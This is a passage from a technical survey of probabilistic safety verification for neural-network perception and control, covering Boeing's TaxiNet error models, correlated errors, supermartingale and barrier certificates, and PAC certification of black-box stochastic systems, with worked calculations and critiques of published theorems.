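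The FACT analysis ignored all transitions that did not occur in the data, so its intervals leave out the uncertainty about their probabilities. TaxiNet never read a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but if the images are independent, this result shows only that the error rate is below 0.0014 with 95 percent confidence. In the three-strip model, this misreading would nearly always cause a failure on the same step, because the controller would turn the aircraft further left or let it run off the left edge. The true failure probability can therefore lie above FACT's interval more often than the stated confidence level suggests.

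*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the large formula. It calculates a confidence interval for the error rate in each cell and puts the intervals directly into an interval Markov decision process, which a model checker can solve numerically. By the union bound, 95 percent confidence in all 34 entries of TaxiNet's two matrices at once would require a confidence level of about 99.85 percent for each interval.

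They also correct for differences within a cell. In their example, a car must detect an obstacle and brake. The obstacle is easier to detect at the near end of a distance range than at the far end, so an interval for the average detection rate may not contain the rate at the far end. They fit a smooth curve to the data and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes within the cell. In simulations with a known detection rate, the widened model's safety range contained the true safety probability at every cell width tested. Without widening, it did so only for very small cells. The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each cell as the true rate does, which cannot be proved from the data.

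### Errors that persist

A narrow confidence interval does not help if the chain is wrong. The chain's most important assumption is that errors at successive steps are independent once the aircraft's true position and heading are known. TaxiNet reads a left heading as straight with probability 0.043. If the aircraft keeps heading left and the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.043³ = 0.00008. If instead a shadow causes the error and stays in view for all three steps, that probability is 0.043, more than 500 times as high. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases because it does not include the order of the images.

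This assumption can also make the chain too pessimistic. If one misreading is enough for a failure, errors concentrated in a few runs cause fewer failures than independent errors, as in the earlier defective-sensor example. Let q be the error rate in a run, which may vary between runs with the light. The average of q³ over all runs is at least the cube of the average q, so variation between runs makes three errors in a row more likely. For the same reason, it also makes error-free runs more likely.

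The three-strip aircraft over-turns in two steps with probability 0.0125 if the errors are independent. The probability rises to 0.043 if every lighting condition that causes the second unnecessary right turn also causes the first, and falls to 0 if no condition causes both. The matrices are consistent with all three cases.

Simulator tests give direct evidence that TaxiNet's errors persist. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran an early version in a flight simulator more than 4,000 times, for 30 seconds each. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line and at an angle of up to 30 degrees to it. It left the runway in 9.1 percent of the runs. When the failed runs were repeated with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft tracked the centre line properly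 every time, so the network's errors had caused the failures.

On clear afternoons, TaxiNet's performance fluctuated as the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image. The fluctuations disappeared when Fremont and colleagues switched off shadows in the simulator. The shadow hardly moves within a 30-second run, so it can affect every image in the run. TaxiNet also performed poorly in the early morning and steered off the runway at an intersection, where the usual markings were hidden. Retraining on more varied images removed the dependence on time of day. The best version from this general retraining reduced the share of runs that left the runway to 0.6 percent, but it still had trouble at the intersection.

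An assessor can't use these percentages to check the Markov chain's results, because the starting states differ and the network may differ. An assessor could test whether errors are independent by recording complete runs and counting how often one error follows another in the same true state. If the error rate after an error is much higher than the rate in the confusion matrix, the chain needs another variable for whatever causes the errors.

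### Representative images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also explicitly assume that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that the test images are independent samples from it. The second assumption is doubtful for frames from the same drive. If the 7,035 images of a straight heading came in sequences of 100 nearly identical frames, they would contain about as much information as 70 independent images. The 95 percent margin of error for the estimate of 0.304 would then be about 0.11 instead of 0.011.

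The fixed distribution matters even with unlimited data, because an error rate measured over a mixture of weather and lighting applies only to that mixture. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore describe their result as an average-case analysis. Boeing was more interested in the trends in the result than in the exact probabilities, and was retraining the network based on the confusion matrices. Knowing that a more accurate network leads to fewer failures is useful for retraining, even if the failure probabilities are uncertain.

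### Separate tables for light and dark

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split Boeing's images by brightness. TaxiNet read the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of the bright images but in only 53.87 percent of the dark ones. For an aircraft in the centre strip and heading straight, it read both position and heading correctly in 964 bright images, and in 44 it got the position right but misread the heading as left. In the dark images, the corresponding counts were 499 and 621. The overall rate of 0.304 combines a low rate in bright images with a much higher one in dark images, and the higher rate applies at every step when an aircraft taxis in the dark.

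Watson and colleagues call a fixed number of steps under one condition a scenario. They combined two scenarios of 20 steps each and calculated the highest failure probability for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9:

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
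| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Mixed at random | Mixed at random | 0.307 |

The last row uses a single table for all images, as in the original study. If half of the runs were entirely bright and half entirely dark, the average failure probability would be at most 0.29, close to the single table's 0.307. The single table's main fault here is that it does not show the eighteenfold difference between bright and dark runs.

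For each scenario, the method calculates a matrix A of the probabilities of ending in each safe state from each starting state, and a list b of the failure probabilities from each starting state. The failure probabilities for two scenarios in sequence are b₁ + A₁b₂. In Watson and colleagues' example with two safe states, a run from state 1 fails with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 and in state 2 with probability 0.2. A run from state 2 fails with probability 0.1. Two such scenarios in a row, starting from state 1, fail with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. Calculating A and b for all the TaxiNet scenarios took about 80 seconds, after which long sequences took little extra time.

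When the order of the scenarios is unknown, the method relies on finding a condition that every scenario preserves. In the example, if neither state has a probability above 0.7 at the start, the scenario fails with a probability of at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17, and the surviving runs meet the same condition again. (The article gives 0.15, which is too low for this condition.) After k scenarios, the failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − 0.17)ᵏ, or 0.61 for k = 5. If several kinds of scenario preserve the condition and have the same limit on failure probability, the bound holds for any order.

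The method still treats errors within each scenario as independent, so it accounts only for changes in conditions that someone has anticipated. For example, a shadow that appears in only some bright runs remains a problem unless an expert gives it its own scenario, with enough labelled images for every position and heading.

### Guarantees without independent errors

The group's *Assumption Generation* study uses no error probabilities and allows TaxiNet's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm computes which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe, and a monitor stops the system before the controller can act on any other sequence. The safety guarantee does not depend on how often errors occur or whether they persist.

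The monitor depends on a perfect model of the aircraft's motion. In the three-strip version, it has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. Because the starting state is known and each command has exactly one result, the monitor can infer the true state from the past commands, without relying on the camera. A gust of wind or a slipping wheel would make this inference wrong.

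In the model, the monitor also stops the aircraft exactly when its next move would otherwise be a failure, so every failure becomes a stop. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, but more slowly if the network is more accurate. The monitor makes the modelled aircraft safe but no more likely to complete its route.

Another approach is to bound the size of perception errors instead of estimating their frequency. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses conformal prediction to calculate a separate error margin for each region of the state space. A reachability tool then allows for any error within the margin. If position errors reach 1 metre near the centre line and 4 metres near the edge, a single margin would have to be 4 metres everywhere, whereas separate margins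 keep the reachable sets small near the centre. On a standard test problem in which a car must climb a hill, the sets were much smaller than with margins that depend only on time. A follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), uses a genetic algorithm to search for the regions that give the tightest margins.

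The reachability calculation allows any sequence of errors within the margins, including the same error at every step. As with the conformal bounds for camera-steered vehicles, a margin calibrated on whole runs accounts for errors that persist from step to step, while one calibrated on individual images needs the union bound to cover a whole run.

### Monitoring the assumptions during use

Any of these guarantees can fail if conditions change after the analysis. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate during operation whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. They first verify the system under explicit assumptions about, for example, sensor noise and the model of motion. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that outputs the probability that the assumption holds, and they combine these probabilities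 into a single confidence value. In tests on a simulated car and an underwater vehicle, the combined value predicted safety violations better than the individual monitors did.

The monitors have to be calibrated, so when one outputs 0.9, the assumption should hold about 90 percent of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues also define a one-sided error that counts only overconfidence, since a false alarm is safer than a missed alarm. They prove limits on the error of the combined value if the individual monitors are well calibrated and breaking an assumption usually leads to a failure.

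When safety requires every assumption to hold, an assessor can combine the monitors by multiplying their outputs. If two monitors give 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72. This relies on conditional independence, so correlated errors are a problem for the monitors too. Without independence, the probability that both assumptions hold can be from 0.7 to 0.8. With ten monitors at 0.9 each, the product is 0.35, but the true probability can be from 0 to 0.9. Calibration does not narrow this range, because it concerns each monitor separately. To narrow it, an assessor needs data on how often the assumptions fail together, such as recordings in which the same low sun increases the camera's errors and makes the images unlike those in the test set.

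## Stochastic control benchmarks proved with one-step decrease conditions

The aircraft studies combine single steps into a probability for a whole run by following the system from cell to cell. Badings and colleagues instead search for one function of the state that falls on average at every step. Its values at the starting and unsafe states give an upper bound on the probability of failure for a run of any length. With this method they proved success probabilities of up to 0.999999 for neural controllers on simulated tasks much simpler than an aircraft encounter.

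### Three conditions on one function

In a reach-avoid task, the system has to reach a goal region without first entering an unsafe region. Let ρ be the required probability of success. A reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function V of the state that is never negative and meets three conditions:

- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the goal where V is below 1/(1 − ρ), the expected value of V one step later is lower than its present value by at least a fixed amount ε > 0.

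If such a function exists, the system succeeds with probability at least ρ from every starting state. For ρ = 0.99, the threshold is 100. Suppose each run stops when it reaches the goal or a state where V is at least 100. Until then, V falls by at least ε per step on average. Because V cannot fall below 0, the expected number of steps before stopping is at most 1/ε, so a run stops with probability 1.

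The expected value of V at the stop is at most its value at the start, which is at most 1. If more than 1 percent of runs stopped at a value of 100 or more, they would contribute more than 0.01 × 100 = 1 to this average, and the other runs could not lower it because V is never negative. At least 99 percent of runs therefore stop in the goal without passing through an unsafe state, where V would have been at least 100.

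Ville's inequality is the general result behind this argument. If a non-negative supermartingale starts at v, the probability that it ever reaches a level c is at most v/c. The same inequality gave the bound of 0.1 for the vehicle between the dock and the cliff.

The bound does not grow with the length of the run because the value of V at a state already includes all later risk. With ρ = 0.99, dividing V by 100 gives a bound on the failure probability from each state. Suppose this bound is 0.01 in the present state, and a gust moves the vehicle with probability 0.1 to a state where it is 0.05. The gust contributes 0.005 to the expected bound after the step, so the bound can average at most 0.005/0.9 ≈ 0.0056 over the remaining outcomes. Any increase in the bound must be offset in this way by decreases in other outcomes, whereas the union bound adds a new amount at every step.

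### From cell centres to whole cells

No computer can test the conditions at infinitely many states one by one. Badings and colleagues divide the state space into cells, test the centre of each cell, and require a margin large enough to cover all its other points. (Testing sampled states without a margin would leave gaps between them.)

The margin comes from Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant of a function limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Let L_π, L_f and L_V be Lipschitz constants of the controller, the equations of motion and V, and let τ limit the distance from a cell's centre to any other point in the cell. Moving from the centre to another point changes the action by at most L_π·τ, the next state by at most L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ, and the value of V there by at most K·τ, where

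K = L_V · L_f · (1 + L_π).

The expected value of V therefore falls from every point in the cell if

expected V one step after the centre < lowest V in the cell − K·τ.

Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on V in the cell. The verifier bounds the expected value of V from above by splitting the possible noise into at least 144 pieces and using an upper bound on V for each piece.

### Why the logarithm helps

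For ρ = 0.999999, V must rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least 1,000,000 at the unsafe ones. In the study's simplest task, these regions are 1.15 units apart, so L_V is at least about 870,000. The margin K·τ is then very large unless the cells are very small.

Badings and colleagues therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of V. Call it W. It only has to rise from 0 to ln(1,000,000) = 13.8, which requires a slope of 12 instead of 870,000. The decrease condition becomes

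ln(expected value of e^W one step later) ≤ W − ε,

so e^W is a valid reach-avoid supermartingale and the same proof applies.

The margin now reduces V by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. Suppose ρ = 0.9999, W is at least 5 in a cell (so V is at least 148), K is 20 for W, and τ is 0.001. The logarithmic condition requires the expected value of V to be below 145.5, a reduction of 2 percent. A direct check of V would have to allow for a slope up to 10,000 times as large, which would make the margin 200. The expected value would then have to be below −52, which is impossible because V is non-negative. For the direct check to be as easy to satisfy as the logarithmic one, the cells would have to be more than 60 times narrower in every coordinate.

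The other improvement is a tighter estimate of the networks' Lipschitz constants. The usual estimate multiplies together the largest amplification of each layer. In an example from the study, a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons has layer amplifications of 5 and 2, so the estimate is 10. But most of the first layer's amplification goes to the neuron that the second layer amplifies less, and weighting the neurons accordingly lowers the estimate to 6. The two neurons' effects also partly cancel. A further refinement accounting for this lowers the estimate to 4, the exact value for this network.

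The logarithm also helps bound how long a run can take, which the unlimited horizon leaves open. While a run continues, the expected value of e^W falls by a factor of at least e^ε per step. If W is never below −20, the probability that a run is still going after t steps is at most e^(20 − εt). With ε = 0.1, this bound is about two in a billion after 400 steps. The functions learned for ρ = 0.999999 ranged from about −20 to 75, but the study does not report their values of ε.

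### The search also changes the controller

The method starts with a controller from ordinary reinforcement learning. A learner trains W to meet the three conditions at random states, and a verifier then checks the cells. If the condition fails at the tested point, the verifier returns that point to the learner as a counterexample. If the check fails only because the margin is too large, the verifier splits the cell and tries again. A typical task takes 3 to 10 rounds, each with about 20 seconds of verification.

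The learner adjusts both the controller and W, which makes a proof easier to find. But the proof applies to the adjusted controller, not the one the operator supplied, so the operator would have to measure its speed or energy use again. An assessor who must judge the supplied controller could keep it fixed and train only W, but the reported success rates do not cover that case.

Badings and colleagues compared their method with their own implementation of Žikelić and colleagues' 2023 method, which uses V directly and the simpler Lipschitz estimate. They ran each task with ten random seeds and a 30-minute limit, and counted a setting as solved if at least eight seeds succeeded. The highest probability they tried was 0.999999.

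| Task | State variables | Highest ρ proved | Mean time | Highest ρ, earlier method | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.999999 | 42 s | 0.999 | 699 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 0.999999 | 175 s | none | – |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.999999 | 137 s | 0.8 | 721 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.999999 | 137 s | 0.8 | 252 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 0.999999 | 454 s | below 0.9 | – |
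| Planar robot | 3 | 0.9999 | 400 s | none | – |

The new method needed little extra time to prove higher reliability. On the linear system, it took 47 seconds for ρ = 0.8 and 42 seconds for ρ = 0.999999. On the pendulum, most of the gain came from the logarithm. The method reached 0.999999 with the logarithm and the simpler Lipschitz estimate, but at most 0.9 with the better estimate and no logarithm. On the planar robot, it needed both the logarithm and the better estimate.

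A preliminary test with a four-variable drone reached 0.9999 within 90 minutes, but only for 5 of 10 seeds. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of cells. The initial grid has about 90,000 cells for the linear system and about 1.3 million for the drone, even though the drone's τ is six times as large. With the same τ as in two dimensions, the drone would need 1.6 billion cells.

The method also worked with starting controllers from four other training algorithms, but no single choice of training settings solved every task. Several pendulum controllers failed with one choice. Another choice worked on the pendulum, but some controllers trained for a million steps failed on other tasks.

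### What 0.999999 depends on

The figure has no confidence level because it comes from a proof rather than a sample. It holds for every starting state, so it needs no operational profile. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are exact, the controller receives the true state, and the noise is bounded and drawn independently at each step from a known distribution.

At this level of reliability, small modelling errors can contribute more to the probability of failure than the certified limit allows. Suppose the noise model leaves out a gust that occurs once in 100,000 steps and always causes a crash. A run of 100 steps then fails with a probability of about 0.001, a thousand times the certified limit. Few engineers know a noise distribution well enough to exclude such an event. Wind that lasts for many steps also violates the independence assumption, as a pilot's repeated mistakes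 do in the collision avoidance model.

The simplest benchmark, a linear system, hardly tests control under uncertainty. Its starting states lie just outside the goal, and the noise moves the first coordinate by at most 0.01 per step. A hand calculation with the published equations shows that a constant command of −0.2 on the right-hand side and 0.2 on the left takes the system from any starting state into the goal in one step, whatever the noise, so this simple controller succeeds with probability 1. Proving 0.999999 for a neural controller on this task is therefore evidence of a strong proof method, but not of a controller that copes with difficult noise.

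The guarantee also covers the system's state only at discrete time steps. In the harder layout, the obstacles are 0.2 wide and one full-strength command can move the first coordinate by 0.45, so a run could cut across the corner of an obstacle between two steps and still count as safe.

### Noisy observations and finite horizons

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the assumption that the controller sees the true state. The network receives the state plus a random error, while the certificate, called a barrier certificate, remains a function B of the true state. Because B concerns only safety, with no goal to reach, its expected value may stay constant but must not rise. If B is at least 1 on unsafe states, the probability of ever reaching one from a start s₀ is at most B(s₀).

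This bound depends on the starting state, so an assessor can average it over an operational profile, as with the cell bounds for collision avoidance. It still requires observation errors to be independent from step to step, which TaxiNet's errors in the shadow of its own aircraft are not.

With enough noise, a system may be certain to fail eventually, and an infinite-horizon bound is then useless. Zhi and colleagues therefore also allow the expected value of B to rise by up to c at each step. If B is at least λ on unsafe states, then

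probability of failure within T steps ≤ (B(s₀) + c·T)/λ.

Errors now add up at a rate of c per step. With B(s₀) = 0.01, c = 0.0005 and λ = 1, the bound is 0.06 for 100 steps and 0.51 for 1,000, and becomes uninformative after 1,980. The bound is still better than a union bound that adds up the full risk of every step, because c covers only the risk that B does not already include.

They also give an exponential bound, which was tighter than the linear one for long horizons in their experiments. It requires the expected next value of B to be at most B/α + β, for constants α and β. The theorem as printed is missing a condition. Adding β ≥ 1 − 1/α repairs it, because the inequality then still holds if B stays at 1 after a failure. To see the problem without this condition, consider a system that fails with probability 0.1 at every step, and let B be 0 on safe states and 1 on unsafe ones. The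 printed requirement holds with α = 2 and β = 0.1, and the formula gives a failure probability of at most 0.2 for any horizon, although the system will almost surely fail eventually.

The experiments covered a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and two standard control problems, Tora and B1. Finding an infinite-horizon certificate took 5 to 39 minutes on average. The resulting lower bounds on safety were below the simulated success rates, as they should be. A network trained only to meet the conditions can give a valid but very loose bound, so Zhi and colleagues added a training term that moves the bound closer to the simulated rate. This improved the lower bounds by 47.5 percent on average. The added term cannot make a proof wrong, because the verifier still checks the conditions after training.

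Another variant checks for a decrease over two steps instead of one, with a limit c on any rise in between. These certificates took about 25 percent less time to find, but the bound on the failure probability rises from B(s₀) to 2·B(s₀) + c. For proofs that failure is impossible, the two-step search succeeded in two cases where the one-step search had failed, one on the cart and one on Tora.

### Reusing a certificate after a local change

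A certificate depends on the equations of motion in every cell, so a local change, such as a wet floor in one room, can invalidate it. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how to recover part of the guarantee without retraining. The method requires knowing which states the change affects, but not how the system now behaves there.

Their solution treats the whole affected region as if entering it meant failure. Let m be the lowest value of V in this region. Everywhere else, the decrease condition still holds, so by Ville's inequality the system enters the region with a probability of at most 1/m. The new guarantee is

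the smaller of ρ and 1 − 1/m.

If m is below 1, the old certificate guarantees nothing. Otherwise, this is the best guarantee it can give for every possible change in the region, including one that leaves the robot stuck there permanently.

In the paper's example, a robot moves between the rooms of a warehouse, and a certificate guarantees a success probability of 0.88 for the trip from room 4 to room 5. An obstacle then appears in room 2, which is not on the way. The lowest value of V in room 2 is about 3.3, so the guarantee falls to 0.70. The robot may be just as safe as before, but V is too low in room 2 to prove it. Training did not require V to be high there because room 2 was originally safe.

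Longer routes consist of several trips, each with its own controller and certificate. A route's guarantee is the product of its trips' guarantees, because each one holds for every state in which the previous trip can end. After a change in room 2, the original route from room 0 to room 8 has no guarantee, but a route through rooms 3, 4 and 7 still has a guarantee of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62 = 0.34. Averaged over changes in seven different rooms, the best route had a guarantee of 0.38. Starting a new search from the old certificates raised this to 0.42, while training new certificates from scratch gave 0.20. Certifying a single trip from scratch took an average of 15 minutes of computing time, and reuse took about a thousandth of that.

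### Certificates from value functions

Training a separate certificate network may sometimes be unnecessary. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already estimate a value function, the expected sum of future rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, this function can itself serve as a certificate.

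In the simplest case, the system stays in the goal once it gets there. Let the reward be 1 per step in the goal and 0 elsewhere, and let U be the value function with discount factor γ. Outside the goal, U equals γ times its expected next value, so it rises on average as the system approaches the goal. Subtracting U from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), gives the certificate, a function that is never negative and falls on average. If γ = 0.9 and each step toward the goal is certain to succeed, U is 10 in the goal, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away, so the certificate's values are 0, 1 and 1.9. The theorem also covers more complicated tasks, such as visiting two regions repeatedly while avoiding a third. It requires a bound on the expected time to reach the rewarded states, so that the decrease doesn't become arbitrarily small.

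Abate and colleagues tested the idea in a slippery 20-by-20 maze, where they could calculate U exactly. For each of eight tasks, they used one controller that succeeds with probability 1 and one that does not. The certificate was valid for all eight successful controllers and for none of the others. In a continuous state space, a network would only approximate U, so a verifier would have to check the decrease condition with a margin for every cell. They leave that test to future work.

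The theorem applies only to controllers that succeed with probability 1, so it cannot certify one that fails once in a million runs. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) extends such results by combining two proofs. The first shows that the system stays in some region forever with probability at least p, and the second shows that it succeeds with probability 1 as long as it stays there. Together, they prove success with probability at least p. The first proof again uses a non-negative function that is at least 1 outside the region and does not rise on average inside it.

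The paper illustrates this with a random walk that moves up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49. Starting from 10, the walk reaches 0 with probability 0.670. With the region 0 to 49, the certificate proves that this probability is at least 0.619, and extending the region to 99 raises the bound to 0.664. The paper also proves that a suitable region exists for any desired precision, provided the task's outcome does not depend on any finite initial part of the run. A search can still fail, because the matching function may be too complicated for a small network or too steep for a grid of practical size.

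## Black-box systems certified for most states but not all

The decrease conditions in the stochastic control benchmarks must hold at every state, and checking them requires the equations of motion and the noise distribution. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, use only observed transitions, each a pair of a state and the state that followed it. However, their certificate covers only one step of a run, and it leaves out some states. They argue that an operator can apply it afresh at every step, but a controller may steer the system into the states it leaves out.

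### One claim with three probabilities

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The certificate makes the following claim:

With confidence of at least 1 − δ, at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the safe states have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of staying safe at the next step.

Here α₂ limits the risk from random disturbances at a single state, α₁ is the share of the safe set (by volume) where that limit may not hold, and δ is the chance that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate. Suppose a robot may move on 100 square metres of floor, α₁ and α₂ are both 0.05, and δ is 0.000001. If the certificate is correct, the robot's next step from any point on at least 95 square metres keeps it on the permitted floor with a probability of at least 0.95. The certificate gives no bound on the risk in the other 5 square metres.

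### Deriving the claim

The certificate is a function h of the state that equals −1 outside the safe set and is a non-negative polynomial inside it. If a transition from a safe state x to x′ satisfies h(x′) ≥ γ·h(x), where γ is between 0 and 1, then h(x′) is non-negative and x′ is safe. The procedure solves a linear program to find polynomial coefficients that satisfy this inequality at all N sampled transitions. The program allows a common slack in the inequalities, but the procedure issues a certificate only if the slack is zero.

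The scenario approach, a method from robust optimization, bounds how often such a solution fails on new samples. If the program can adjust m numbers, about m of the sampled constraints are enough to determine its solution, and the others act as tests that the solution has passed. With confidence 1 − β, the probability that a new transition violates the inequality is at most α if

α ≥ (2/N)·(ln(1/β) + m).

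For N = 10,000, β = 0.000001 and m = 10, this gives α = 0.0002 × (13.8 + 10) = 0.0048. A system that starts from a safe state drawn uniformly at random leaves the safe set in one step with a probability of at most 0.0048.

Markov's inequality gives separate bounds for the states and the disturbances. Let p(x) be the probability, over the disturbances, of leaving the safe set from state x. Its average over the safe set is at most 0.0048. If p(x) were at least α₂ on more than a fraction α₁ of the set, the average would exceed α₁·α₂. So for any α₁ and α₂ whose product is 0.0048, such as about 0.069 each, p(x) is below α₂ on all but at most a fraction α₁ of the set. An assessor who wants α₂ = 0.01 has to accept α₁ = 0.48, which leaves almost half of the safe set uncovered.

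The polynomial is unnecessary in this version. If all its coefficients are zero, h is 0 inside the safe set and −1 outside, and the inequality holds exactly when x′ is safe. The program can therefore reach zero slack if and only if no sampled transition leaves the safe set. The certificate amounts to counting exits, so the exact binomial bound used for camera-steered vehicles applies. For 10,000 transitions without an exit, this bound gives α = 0.0014 instead of 0.0048, and α₁ = α₂ = 0.037 instead of 0.069.

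### The examples

Wu and colleagues tested nine mathematical systems with two to seven state variables, using δ = 0.000001 and α₁ = α₂ = 0.05. The version above certified five, each in less than a second. For the other four, they used a version with a separate bound for each state, which is a one-step form of Zhi and colleagues' finite-horizon certificate. With h equal to 1 outside the safe set, the probability of leaving the set from x is at most h(x) + λ, where λ is the permitted rise in the expected value of h. To estimate the expected value, they simulated at least several hundred disturbances from each sampled state.

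| System | State variables | Transitions, basic version | Certified | States × disturbances, state-dependent version | Average bound on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system | 2 | 15,053 | yes | 3,764 × 1,357 | 0.010 |
| Polynomial system | 6 | 63,053 | yes | 15,764 × 1,357 | 0.010 |
| Predator–prey model | 2 | 15,053 | no | 27,164 × 631 | 0.176 |
| Lorenz model | 7 | 114,253 | no | 28,564 × 340 | 0.514 |

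They describe the sample size as independent of the number of state variables, but it depends on the number of coefficients, and their polynomial has 2ⁿ coefficients for n variables. The basic version therefore needs 114,253 transitions for the Lorenz model. Counting exits would require 5,520 transitions for the same claim in any dimension.

In the predator–prey model, the guaranteed probability of staying safe varied considerably from state to state. It was 0.30 at a state near the edge of the safe set, where simulation gave 0.44, and 0.97 at a state near the centre, where simulation gave 1.00.

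Another version keeps the basic certificate but samples several disturbances per state. With 1,000 states and one disturbance each, Wu and colleagues guarantee a 0.80 probability of no exit for 80 percent of states. With ten disturbances each, they report 0.96 for the same share. Their theorem gives only about 0.90 here, but a direct calculation supports a stronger claim than the reported 0.96. For at least 80 percent of states, the probability that any of ten new disturbances causes an exit is at most 0.188, so the probability for a single disturbance is at most 0.021. Spreading the same 10,000 transitions over 10,000 different states would give almost the same result (0.019), so the improvement comes from the additional data. Repeated disturbances help mainly when new states are hard to sample.

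The only reinforcement-learning controller in the study follows another car in the driving simulator CARLA. The gap must stay between 5 and 15 metres and the speed difference within 20 km/h, while the leading car's speed varies at random between 45 and 75 km/h. The basic version of the method gave no certificate even for α₁ = α₂ = 0.5. The state-dependent version gave an average one-step safety probability of 0.84, with bounds valid for about 95 percent of states. If 0.84 applied at every state the car visited, the guarantee for ten steps would be about 0.175.

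### Volume against visits

Wu and colleagues intend the certificate for repeated use during operation. They argue that volume remains a valid measure wherever the system goes, because whether a state is safe depends on where it lies in the safe set and not on how often the system visits it. Visits do not change which states are safe, but the probability that the system is currently in an uncovered state depends on where the controller has taken it.

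For example, a vehicle drives along a 100-metre road that ends at a cliff. At each step, the controller halves the distance to the edge, until the vehicle is within 0.4 metres and the next step takes it over. A step is safe from 99.6 percent of the road, so the average probability of leaving the road in one step is 0.004. This is below 0.0048, so the claim derived above is true. Yet every vehicle comes within 0.4 metres of the edge after at most eight steps and then falls, so the failure probability per trajectory is 1.

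A sample of 10,000 transitions would expose this strip, because about 40 would start in it. If the strip is 1 millimetre wide, there is a 90 percent chance that no sample starts in it and the procedure issues a certificate. Every run still goes over the cliff within 18 steps. Raising the confidence level would not help, because the certificate is true.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate does not guarantee safety for every possible trajectory, and they consider such a guarantee infeasible for black-box stochastic systems. They still describe the certificate as a rigorous step-by-step assurance that the system remains safe. The cliff example shows that the certificate is more limited than they acknowledge, since every trajectory can fail even when the certificate is valid.

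### Repairing the inference

One remedy is to sample the states that the controller visits. Wu and colleagues' theorems hold for any distribution of states, provided the samples come from it. An assessor could record 10,000 runs of 50 steps and check one randomly chosen step from each. If none of these steps is an exit, the exact bound is 0.0014 per step at the same confidence level, and the union bound gives 0.069 for the run. But with the runs already recorded, it is better to check every step of each run. If every run is safe, the bound of 0.0014 applies to a whole run.

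Another remedy is to bound the probability of visiting a region in terms of its volume. Suppose that at every step, the probability that the system is in any given region is at most c times that region's share of the total volume. The probability of leaving is then at most c·α at each step and c·α·T within T steps. With c = 5, α = 0.0014 and T = 20, the latter is 0.14. Random disturbances can limit c. If they spread the vehicle's next position evenly over at least 20 metres of the 100-metre road, c is at most 5. In the cliff example, the controller can concentrate all runs in 0.4 percent of the road, so c is at least 250 and the bound is useless. Establishing c requires knowledge of the noise, so the system is no longer a complete black box.

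The remaining option is a condition that holds at every state, as the supermartingale conditions do. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) obtains one from samples, but requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state and a Lipschitz constant for the system's motion. The tool simulates transitions from each cell of the state space and draws a ball around each observed next state, large enough to contain the next states from all other points in the cell under the same disturbance. The number of balls entirely inside a target cell gives a lower limit on the transition probability, and the number that touch it gives an upper limit. These limits apply to every state in the starting cell, so an interval Markov decision process can combine them into a bound for whole trajectories.

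A Lipschitz constant lets an assessor rule out an unsafe strip between samples. The cliff example has no such constant, because the vehicle's motion changes abruptly at the edge of the strip. If an assessor assumed one, the bound could be wrong. Wu and colleagues avoid Lipschitz constants because these constants are often unknown.

### Counting unsafe inputs

The difference between how much of the state space a region fills and how often the system visits it also affects methods that measure how often a network chooses an unsafe action. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such method, ε-ProVe. It runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from a region and labels the region safe if all the outputs are safe, or unsafe if all are unsafe. Otherwise it splits the region in half and repeats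 the test on each half, down to a minimum size.

A region in which more than 0.5 percent of the inputs are unsafe passes this test with a probability of at most 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00000002. The method guarantees with 99.9 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of each region labelled safe is unsafe. Unlike an over-approximation, sampling underestimates the range of outputs, so its errors lead to unsafe inputs being labelled safe.

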